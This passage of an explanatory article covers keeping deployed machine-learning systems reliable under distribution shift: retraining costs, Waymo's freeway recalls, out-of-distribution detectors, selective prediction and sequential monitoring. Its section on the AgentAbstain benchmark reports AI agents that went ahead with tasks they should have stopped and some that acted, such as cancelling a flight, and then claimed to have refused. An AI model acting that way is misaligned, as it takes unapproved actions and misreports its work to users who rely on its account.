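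Delay is a bigger obstacle than it looks because k measures the delay in decisions, not days. An assistant that has 100,000 conversations a day and takes a week to retrain has k = 700,000. Over a year it handles 36.5 million conversations, and the bound ρk√T is more than four billion units, although the most it could lose is 36.5 million. Choosing step sizes for the delay lowers the bound to about five million. These bounds describe worst cases. The assistant in the worked example would make only 3,150 extra failures in that week, but that number is low because of the details of the shift, not because of the theorem.

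Feedback also has to be correct, because training can reduce only the recorded losses. If the recorded loss is wrong by up to one cent per decision, the real regret over a million decisions can exceed the recorded regret by up to $20,000, or twenty times the $1,000 cost of adapting. This gap can grow in proportion to T. In the sepsis data, a patient whose illness nobody recognised counted as healthy. Retraining on such records would train a model to give low scores to similar patients.

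A wrong objective does the same kind of damage. An assistant that learns from closed tickets may get better at closing tickets without getting better at solving problems. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, partly because some consequences take years to appear. He also warns that low stakes don't make a deployment safe. A society with many safeguards could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understood.

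### How often can the population change?

The √T limit holds for convex losses in any order, even if the inputs change every day, but regret is measured against a single fixed model. If one model can do well on all the populations, as when the sign reader alternates between day and night, frequent changes need not make the total loss large. If the right answers keep changing, every fixed model is poor, and low regret against the best of them doesn't guarantee a small total loss.

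A fairer comparison is then a model that somebody refits perfectly after every shift. Take ρ = 1 and k = 1 and ignore constants. One adaptation over a million decisions costs √1,000,000 = 1,000 units. If a shift arrives every 10,000 decisions, the system adapts 100 times at a cost of √10,000 = 100 each, which makes 10,000 units. For a shift every m decisions, the total is:

(T/m) × √m = T/√m

| Decisions between shifts | Number of periods | Cost of each adaptation | Total over a million decisions |
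|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 316 | 3,162 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 31,623 |

For a fixed m, the total grows in proportion to T. The system never finishes adapting and keeps losing 1/√m per decision, or one unit every hundred decisions if m is 10,000. A delay of 100 decisions would make each total about ten times larger, even with well-chosen steps.

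### How retraining can make a system worse

A network trained further on recent examples can lose abilities that those examples don't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the operator retrains the sign reader only on photographs from June days, its accuracy at night may fall, and nobody will notice until the nights get longer. Keeping old examples in the training set can help prevent this, but after a concept shift some of them have answers that are now wrong, so the operator has to decide which ones still apply.

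The system can also influence the answers it later learns from. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in a 2020 paper. Suppose a lender charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely:

actual default rate = 5% + 0.5 × predicted rate

A model that predicts 5% produces a default rate of 7.5%. After retraining it predicts 7.5%, and the rate rises to 8.75%. The process settles at 10%, where the prediction matches the default rate and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles like this if the population responds weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. If the 0.5 in the formula were 1.2, each round of retraining would raise the default rate further.

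At 10%, the model looks perfectly calibrated in the lender's records, although half of the defaults happen only because of how the lender used the model's predictions. An ordinary regret calculation also leaves out this harm, because it scores both systems on the same borrowers and outcomes. Christiano's definition would include it, because it counts the later effects of each decision, but someone would first have to estimate those effects.

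Retraining can also fit the model to random variation. A correction fitted to one unusual month will be wrong the next month. In the theory above, the term that grows with the step size already includes this error.

### Scheduled and triggered retraining

An operator can retrain at fixed intervals or wait for evidence of a problem. The best fixed interval is easy to calculate if losses build up steadily. Suppose retraining costs c, and each day since the last retraining adds a to the daily loss. Retraining every τ days costs c/τ + aτ/2 per day on average, which is lowest when:

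τ = √(2c/a)

If retraining costs $20,000 and the daily loss grows by $100 a day, retraining every 20 days keeps the total cost lowest. If shifts arrive suddenly and at irregular times, a fixed schedule means paying for unneeded retraining in quiet periods and retraining too late after a shift. Retraining when an alarm detects a shift should then work better, provided the alarm is reliable.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared the two approaches on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 to predict which borrowers would default, then scored it on each year's new loans through 2018. Retraining used the previous three years of loans and cost 5 units. Recalibration cost 1 unit. It adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing the ranking of borrowers,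 so that about a fifth of the loans with a predicted risk of 20% default.

The triggered policy first measured how much each year's loans differed from recent ones. If the difference was small, the policy left the model unchanged. If the difference was moderate, the policy recalibrated the model only if the predicted probabilities had become inaccurate. If the difference was large, the policy retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if performance had dropped.

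| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUROC and calibration error, added together. The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. It achieved about 60% of yearly retraining's improvement in ranking for about a quarter of the cost. (At the study's prices those three actions cost 7 units, so the 12 probably includes the initial training.) Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error but made it vary more. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the correction, which was flexible and fitted to a single year, followed short-term noise too closely.

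The saving is more convincing than the gain in stability. Rahman and Tabassum chose the triggered policy's thresholds from 23 distinct options using the same nine years on which they reported its results, which makes the policy look better than it should. The 95% intervals for volatility overlap for all four policies. These intervals come from reshuffling the years, which breaks up gradual trends, and the one for the untouched model (0.033 to 0.078) doesn't contain that model's measured volatility, 0.032. Low volatility also doesn't guarantee low cost, since a model that is equally bad every year has no volatility, and the version of the triggered policy with one fewer recalibration was more volatile but had a lower average calibration error, 0.026.

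The policy retrains only when the inputs look unfamiliar, so a pure concept shift would never trigger it, even if accuracy collapsed. The experiment also assumes that every loan's outcome is known by the following year. Many consumer loans run for three years or more, so a real lender would have to retrain on older loans or incomplete records. A three-year window in 2018 also leaves out loans from the 2008 financial crisis, the examples a lender would most want when preparing for another crisis.

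### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo issued two recalls in 2026 because its driverless cars had entered closed freeway lanes. Each recall is a notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that describes a defect and its remedy. The remedy in such cases is a software update, which may or may not involve retraining. Either way, the question is whether correcting a system after it fails keeps the total harm small.

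| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix, in which cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs the first remedy, and freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
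| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second recall, without a finished remedy |

The first recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's filing of 2 July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes, which may have acted together. The cars failed to recognise construction zones, and they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first version, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only as better performance around construction zones. According to the July version, the new software recognised the zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, slowed the car when it might be inside one,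 and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help.

This was Waymo's second attempt. After the Phoenix incidents, it had also restricted freeway driving until it improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. The Bay Area incidents followed within a month.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the second recall covers 4,488 vehicles. It was necessary because cars were still entering closed lanes months after the June remedy. According to the new filing, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, the update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days after the update, three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones.

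It's less clear why the June remedy fell short. The first recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November incidents also involved the sixth, so some of those cars may never have had the fault that Waymo repaired in June. A new kind of closure is a weaker explanation, because about half of the autumn incidents closely resembled those in May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and that the three on 9 November also drove into construction lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that earlier corrective measures had not fixed the problem. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

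The incident counts alone don't show whether the remedy helped. There were 13 incidents in April and May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, but the filings don't give the number of closures the cars passed in each period. The remedy may have cut the risk at each closure while a larger fleet passed more of them.

According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. But a car driving at speed among road workers can kill someone, so ρ is large, and the company couldn't accept a few more incidents in order to learn from them. It limited the harm mainly by taking its cars off freeways. That works only if someone notices the failures quickly and the operator can do without the service for a while.

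Waymo's software fix for how its cars respond to school buses has raised similar doubts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Every affected car had the new software by the time of that filing in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

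*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo has also restricted freeway driving outside California while it evaluates its performance. To return to the state's freeways, the company must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter. The software can still make the same mistakes, but a specialist can take over before a mistake becomes a crash, so the tests are much closer to the low-stakes setting than driverless service was.

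## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar input?

A specialist behind the wheel has to watch the road all the time in case the car makes a mistake. A deployment would need far fewer people if the system could recognise unfamiliar inputs and pass only those to a person. Many methods try to recognise them one input at a time. These methods tend to work well on unfamiliar inputs that look nothing like the training data and poorly on those that resemble it.

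### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input x, where a higher score means a more familiar input. The system accepts the input if s(x) is at least a threshold τ and flags it otherwise.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. A classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k, and converts the logits into probabilities:

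p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The score is the largest p_k. The idea is that a classifier should be less sure of its answer when the input is strange.

The energy score uses the same logits without converting them:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k)

Lower energy indicates a more familiar input, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score. For example, if two inputs have logits (9, 1) and (4, −4), the classifier assigns the first class a probability of 99.97% for both, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. The energies are about −9 and −4, so the second input looks less familiar.

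Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features h, which are the numbers in its last internal layer before the logits. Engineers compute the average features μ_c of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary within classes. The score is:

s(x) = −min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class, with distance measured in units of the normal spread. If the features vary independently, a gap of 5 in a feature adds 25 to the squared distance when that feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10.

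A density model is a separate model that learns how probable each input is under the training distribution. Its score is log p(x).

Engineers usually set τ using data held back from training. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags. AUROC here is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores lower than a random familiar one. Many papers also report FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when its false-alarm rate is 5%.

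### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers don't measure whether an input came from another distribution. Maximum softmax probability measures how clearly one known class fits better than the others, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are. Training doesn't reward a classifier for learning to recognise inputs from another distribution.

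In one example, researchers trained a network on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then gave it photographs of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because a network can tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

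Li and colleagues tested how much a better score could help by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, with labels that a real detector never has. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images (new kinds of object, textures, and plants and animals). On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any score based on those features, which is a little too strong because a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

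Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. Mahalanobis distance uses every feature, but only a few combinations of features distinguish a given set of unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful combinations raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that helped with new objects made detection worse on the other two sets, so an engineer can't know which to keep without knowing what kind of input will arrive.

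A network's confidence can be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so confidence in any one label can reasonably be low even though the image is familiar. Confidence scores separated these photographs from new kinds of object with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about images of striped textures as about familiar objects. Across 14 networks and the three sets, maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

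Density models seem more promising because they describe the training distribution directly. But if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar and q(x) is their density, Bayes' rule gives:

P(unfamiliar | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

Whether an input is likely to be unfamiliar depends on the ratio of q(x), its density among unfamiliar inputs, to p(x), its density among familiar ones. A density model estimates only p(x). In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model gives 2 and −2 the same score because they are equally far from 0. But the unfamiliar density is 7 times the familiar density at 2 and only about 1/400 of it at −2. The perfect density model has an AUROC of 0.86, while a crude rule that treats larger values as less familiar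 has 0.92.

Zhang and Wischik therefore argue for likelihood ratios in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Computing these ratios requires a stand-in for q(x), the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so someone has to guess what those inputs will look like.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that almost any single score will miss some changes in the population of inputs. If two groups of familiar inputs get the same scores, and the first becomes more common in deployment while the second becomes rarer, the population changes but the distribution of scores doesn't. The detector then flags inputs at exactly its false-alarm rate. The proof doesn't show that real shifts are often of this kind.

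### Larger models, ensembles and extra examples

Larger networks trained on broader data learn more features, which improves detection. But the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, which had learned from internet-scale data, missed 56% of the new objects when it used maximum softmax probability and 45% when it used the best of the other confidence scores. The oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect, and the best practical score's AUROC was well below the oracle's. Some networks did much better because their earlier training data came from the same source as the supposedly unfamiliar images.

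*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that a network's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well detectors recognised unfamiliar ones. It tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture and differed only in how developers trained them.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately. If they disagree about an input, the training data do not determine which parameters are right, which is called epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes accurate epistemic uncertainty as a requirement for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. In their test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, a method that tracks uncertainty about the parameters got worse at detecting unfamiliar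 inputs as they added training data of the familiar kind.

Developers can also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a network learned the classes "keyboard" and "porcupine", plus an "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of outside images. This improved detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of familiar classes that were altered or came from a different source. That would make it a poor choice for a sign reader at night, because the signs still belong to familiar classes and the operator wants the system to identify them.

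### Catching errors instead

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a detector should catch wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject some that the model handles correctly and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that papers give catching wrong predictions as the purpose of detectors but score them on how well they recognise distribution shift.

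The ranking of two detection methods can depend on which images count as familiar. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. When every ordinary test image counted as familiar, maximum softmax probability missed 27.5 percentage points more of the unfamiliar images than GradNorm did. When only correctly classified images counted, it missed 16.6 points fewer. Low confidence on a misclassified image is a false alarm under the first rule but useful under the second.

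This reply also weakens some of the evidence from Li and colleagues. They used the confidence scores of a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another to detect unfamiliar inputs, and missed at least 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. But those pairs call for the same judgement as the training data, so accepting them did no harm if the model judged them correctly.

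The reply doesn't help with new classes, such as dogs shown to a network that knows only airplanes, cats and trucks. The network is wrong about every dog, so detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors become the same goal, and both miss the errors it makes confidently. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tried using two scores with separate thresholds, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for likely errors. Adding the score for unfamiliar inputs helped considerably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but barely helped when they were similar.

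### Flawed benchmarks

Some poor results come from mistakes in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, and it scored an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The benchmark treated memos as unfamiliar, but they were in both the model's training data and the data that defined "familiar" for the detector. Correctly accepting memos therefore lowered the detector's score. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC for plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

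With such a leak, a classifier given labels separates the supposedly unfamiliar class almost perfectly, while detectors without labels do badly. In a controlled trial, a test for this pattern caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. It flagged one pair, which is hard for a legitimate reason, because the classes in one set overlap in meaning with those in the other.

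Leaks of this kind therefore don't explain the findings of Li and colleagues, which Balachandran's clean results partly support. Across 19 settings, a classifier with labels had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without labels usually did worse. The gap was only 0.02 to 0.10 in most of the harder settings, though it reached 0.29 for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. Some ImageNet benchmarks have a different fault. Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and others, who found test sets in which more than half of the "unfamiliar" images showed objects from familiar classes.

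A good score can also mislead if the benchmark is too easy. Long et al. (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that most methods perform significantly better when the unfamiliar images differ more in meaning from the familiar ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied networks trained on images from a single domain. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one detector missed 1% of images from other domains but 81% of images of new classes within the same domain. A medical scanner using this detector could therefore fail to flag a disease absent from its training data, even if it reliably rejected non-medical images.

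### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Flags that are right |
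|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

AUROC is the same in every row because it compares one unfamiliar input with one familiar input, regardless of how common each is. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.98. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when unfamiliar inputs are rare, since precision is the share of flags that are correct. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images corresponds to the last row, but many deployments are closer to the first two.

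If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%, with the detection rate unchanged, for half the flags to be correct. With the average performance that Li and colleagues measured for maximum softmax probability, only 6% of flags would be correct.

A detector can be useful even if few of its flags are correct. The assistant in the earlier worked example failed on 10% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones, and a human check cost $2. Checking the 585 flagged inputs costs $1,170 and catches about 14 failures, or $84 per failure. The same number of random checks would catch about 6, at $183 each. The detector more than halves the cost of catching a failure, but checking its flags saves money only if an uncaught failure costs more than $84 on average.

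Testing many inputs together can reveal a change that no single input's score shows. For example, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests batches of tabular data for harmful shift.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the case on. Two numbers describe the result:

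coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers given / inputs answered

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and 70 of those errors are among the 200 inputs where it is least confident. If it abstains on those 200, it answers the other 800 and gets 30 wrong, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 3.75%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 200 would include only about 20 errors, and the risk would still be about 10%. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers the risk but leaves more inputs for people to handle, and they may become the bottleneck, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

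The method needs confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. Choosing a threshold in advance usually requires calibration as well, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration sorts answers into groups b by confidence and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total.

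The sign reader was 84% accurate on the delivery vans. If its average confidence there matched its test accuracy of 96.6%, it would be overconfident by almost 13 points. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. One constant can't correct both daylight and night photographs if the model is equally confident on both but right far less often at night.

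### Confidence under shift

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work on inputs that differ from the training data. Ovadia and others showed that calibration gets worse on such inputs, even where accuracy is partly maintained. Wiles and others found that larger models and larger pretraining datasets tend to improve both calibration and accuracy.

Ranking inputs by confidence can fail too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under disturbances such as cloud and motion blur. On clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. As the disturbances grew stronger, that gain fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, abstaining slightly lowered accuracy on the remaining images.

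Language models can show the same failure. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested several confidence signals on biomedical questions, including the probability of the first word fragment of the answer, agreement among five sampled answers, and the model's own rating from 1 to 5. Under an extreme shift in difficulty, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 0.5, which is close to random. Hu and others had found that confidence rankings stay more reliable than absolute confidence under shift, and they built a correction that relies on the ranking, so it can't work in this case.

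Under less extreme shifts, training and repeated sampling help with calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give calibrated confidence both before and after they reason. After training on mathematics problems, the models' calibration on science and general-knowledge questions was imperfect but better than with most rival methods. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from whether a model's sampled answers agree. When the language of the questions changed, its calibration error was 0.08, against 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities, but the method's formal guarantee no longer applies under that shift.

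### Agents that should stop or ask

An agent may need to abstain in the middle of a task, after some of its actions have taken effect. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task has one change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first task and refuses or asks in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

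The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and abstained correctly in 59.1% of the others. The researchers sorted the runs in which the agent should have abstained into four outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and refused or asked | 59.9% |
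| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Held back, but neither refused nor asked | 17.8% |
| Acted, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The last outcome is the rarest and the most dangerous, because the user believes nothing has happened. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

Many of these failures had little to do with recognising an unfamiliar input. Where the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of failures occurred after a tool had returned evidence of it. Models did worst with conflicting evidence, passing 28% of pairs, and best when they lacked a suitable tool, passing 67%. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

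A model that completed the normal version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the paired version. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more reliably than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but abstained less reliably. Abstention can therefore improve, but it doesn't automatically improve with capability. Developers have released stronger models since this test, so the scores are better evidence of that pattern than of current performance.

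Instead of stopping, an agent can hand the task to a stronger model. In a simple version of this decision, the agent's chance of success is p, the stronger model's is q, success is worth V, and the handover costs c. The agent should hand over if:

p < q − c/V

If success is worth $10, the stronger model succeeds 95% of the time, and the handover costs $2, the agent should hand over when p, its own chance of success, is below 75%. An agent that estimates p at 90% when it is really 60% will keep the task and lose $1.50 on average compared with handing over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a fuller rule that updates p as the agent works. It proves a limit on regret that depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimate is, and poor calibration made the method fail in simulations.

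Agents tend to be poorly calibrated. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents are overconfident, and one report that signs of uncertainty don't predict a task's outcome until the task is nearly complete. By then, handing the task over saves little work and may be too late to prevent an irreversible action.

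Asking the user avoids some wrong guesses, but it takes up the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one busy person. An agent can keep searching while its question waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can also make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has unresolved problems, particularly in the parts of the decision that the questions covered.

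## How can operators tell that performance has fallen when correct answers are missing?

No confidence score catches every mistake, so operators also need to know whether the system as a whole is getting worse. They can check this directly by comparing recent outputs with the correct answers. But a lender learns who defaulted only months after making the loans, and a chatbot's operator may never learn which answers were wrong. Inputs are available immediately, so many operators monitor those instead.

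### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test compares a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones. It calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%, the test reports a shift. For a single number, such as a customer's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two curves:

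Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of a sample at or below z.

A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, and statistical tests on so many at once tend to be weak. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) so compared ways of condensing the inputs before testing them. The best was to run each image through an ordinary classifier and test the probabilities it gave to each class. With ten classes and one test per class, each test used a significance level of 0.5% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

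They made artificial changes to two standard collections of small images. On average across all the changes, this method detected the change 19% of the time with 10 new images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. When they removed some or all of the images of one class, the method missed the change in 60% of trials with 1,000 images.

Some of the shifts that the tests detected were harmless. In one case, a classifier learned to recognise objects from one range of angles and then received pictures from the opposite range. The test correctly detected the shift, but accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had treated as randomly split. The sixes in the two sets differed slightly (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this made no practical difference to the classifier.

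A small p-value doesn't mean a large change, because the p-value also depends on the number of inputs. Suppose night photographs rise from 5% to 6% of the sign reader's traffic. Its accuracy falls by 0.28 percentage points, yet a test comparing 10,000 photographs from each period would typically give a p-value of about 0.002.

Rabanser and colleagues judged whether a shift was harmful by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then checking the original system's accuracy on the inputs that looked most clearly new. This still required some labels (correct answers), but 100 to 1,000 times fewer than labelling the whole sample.

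### What unlabelled inputs can't show

Suppose a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and forgets to update its assistant. Customers ask the same questions and get the same answers, which are now wrong. The general problem takes two lines to state. Let f be a system that answers yes or no:

- World A: inputs come from P(x), and the right answer is always f(x). The error rate is 0%.
- World B: inputs come from P(x), and the right answer is always the opposite of f(x). The error rate is 100%.

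An alarm that depends only on the inputs is equally likely to go off in both worlds, because the inputs are the same. If its false-alarm rate in World A is 5%, it has a 5% chance of detecting the total failure in World B. More inputs or a more sophisticated test can't change this.

The system's outputs and confidence scores don't help either, because they depend only on the inputs. A second model's output helps only if it draws on another source of information about the change, such as the shop's new policy. Detecting a fall in performance therefore requires either some correct answers or an assumption about how correct answers relate to the inputs.

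### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the operator does get some correct answers. Running an ordinary test at the 5% level on each day's new data gives a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 days if nothing has changed. Testing all the data so far each day makes false alarms build up more slowly, because the results overlap. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a test designed for a 10% false-alarm rate. When they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, the rate soon exceeded 10%.

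An operator can divide the allowed false-alarm rate among all the tests. Under one standard scheme with a total of 5%, the sixtieth test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.000008. This makes the monitor slow to detect real problems, because the scheme doesn't account for the overlap between tests.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting avoids the problem by accumulating evidence from one answer to the next. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system's error rate is above a limit ε. After each labelled answer, the gambler's money M changes as follows:

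M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 + λ(z_t − ε))

Here z_t is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. The gambler chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the result.

With a limit of 10% and λ = 10/9, each wrong answer doubles the gambler's money and each right answer reduces it by a ninth. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bets are fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most one in ten, since the gambler's average wealth can't exceed $1.

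In general, an operator who raises the alarm when the money reaches 1/δ has at most a δ chance of ever raising a false one. This guarantee is time-uniform, meaning it holds however long the monitoring lasts and however often the operator looks. It doesn't limit how long a real problem can go undetected. In this example, if the error rate rises to 20%, the money typically grows by about 4.5% per answer and reaches $10 after about 52 labelled answers.

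Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor on closely related mathematics:

1. Before release, use held-back examples to calculate an upper limit U on the system's original risk.
2. As correct answers arrive, calculate a lower limit L on its average risk since deployment began. This limit must hold at all times at once.
3. Raise the alarm if L exceeds U by more than a chosen tolerance.

One test of the monitor used altered images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them was not consistently harmful.

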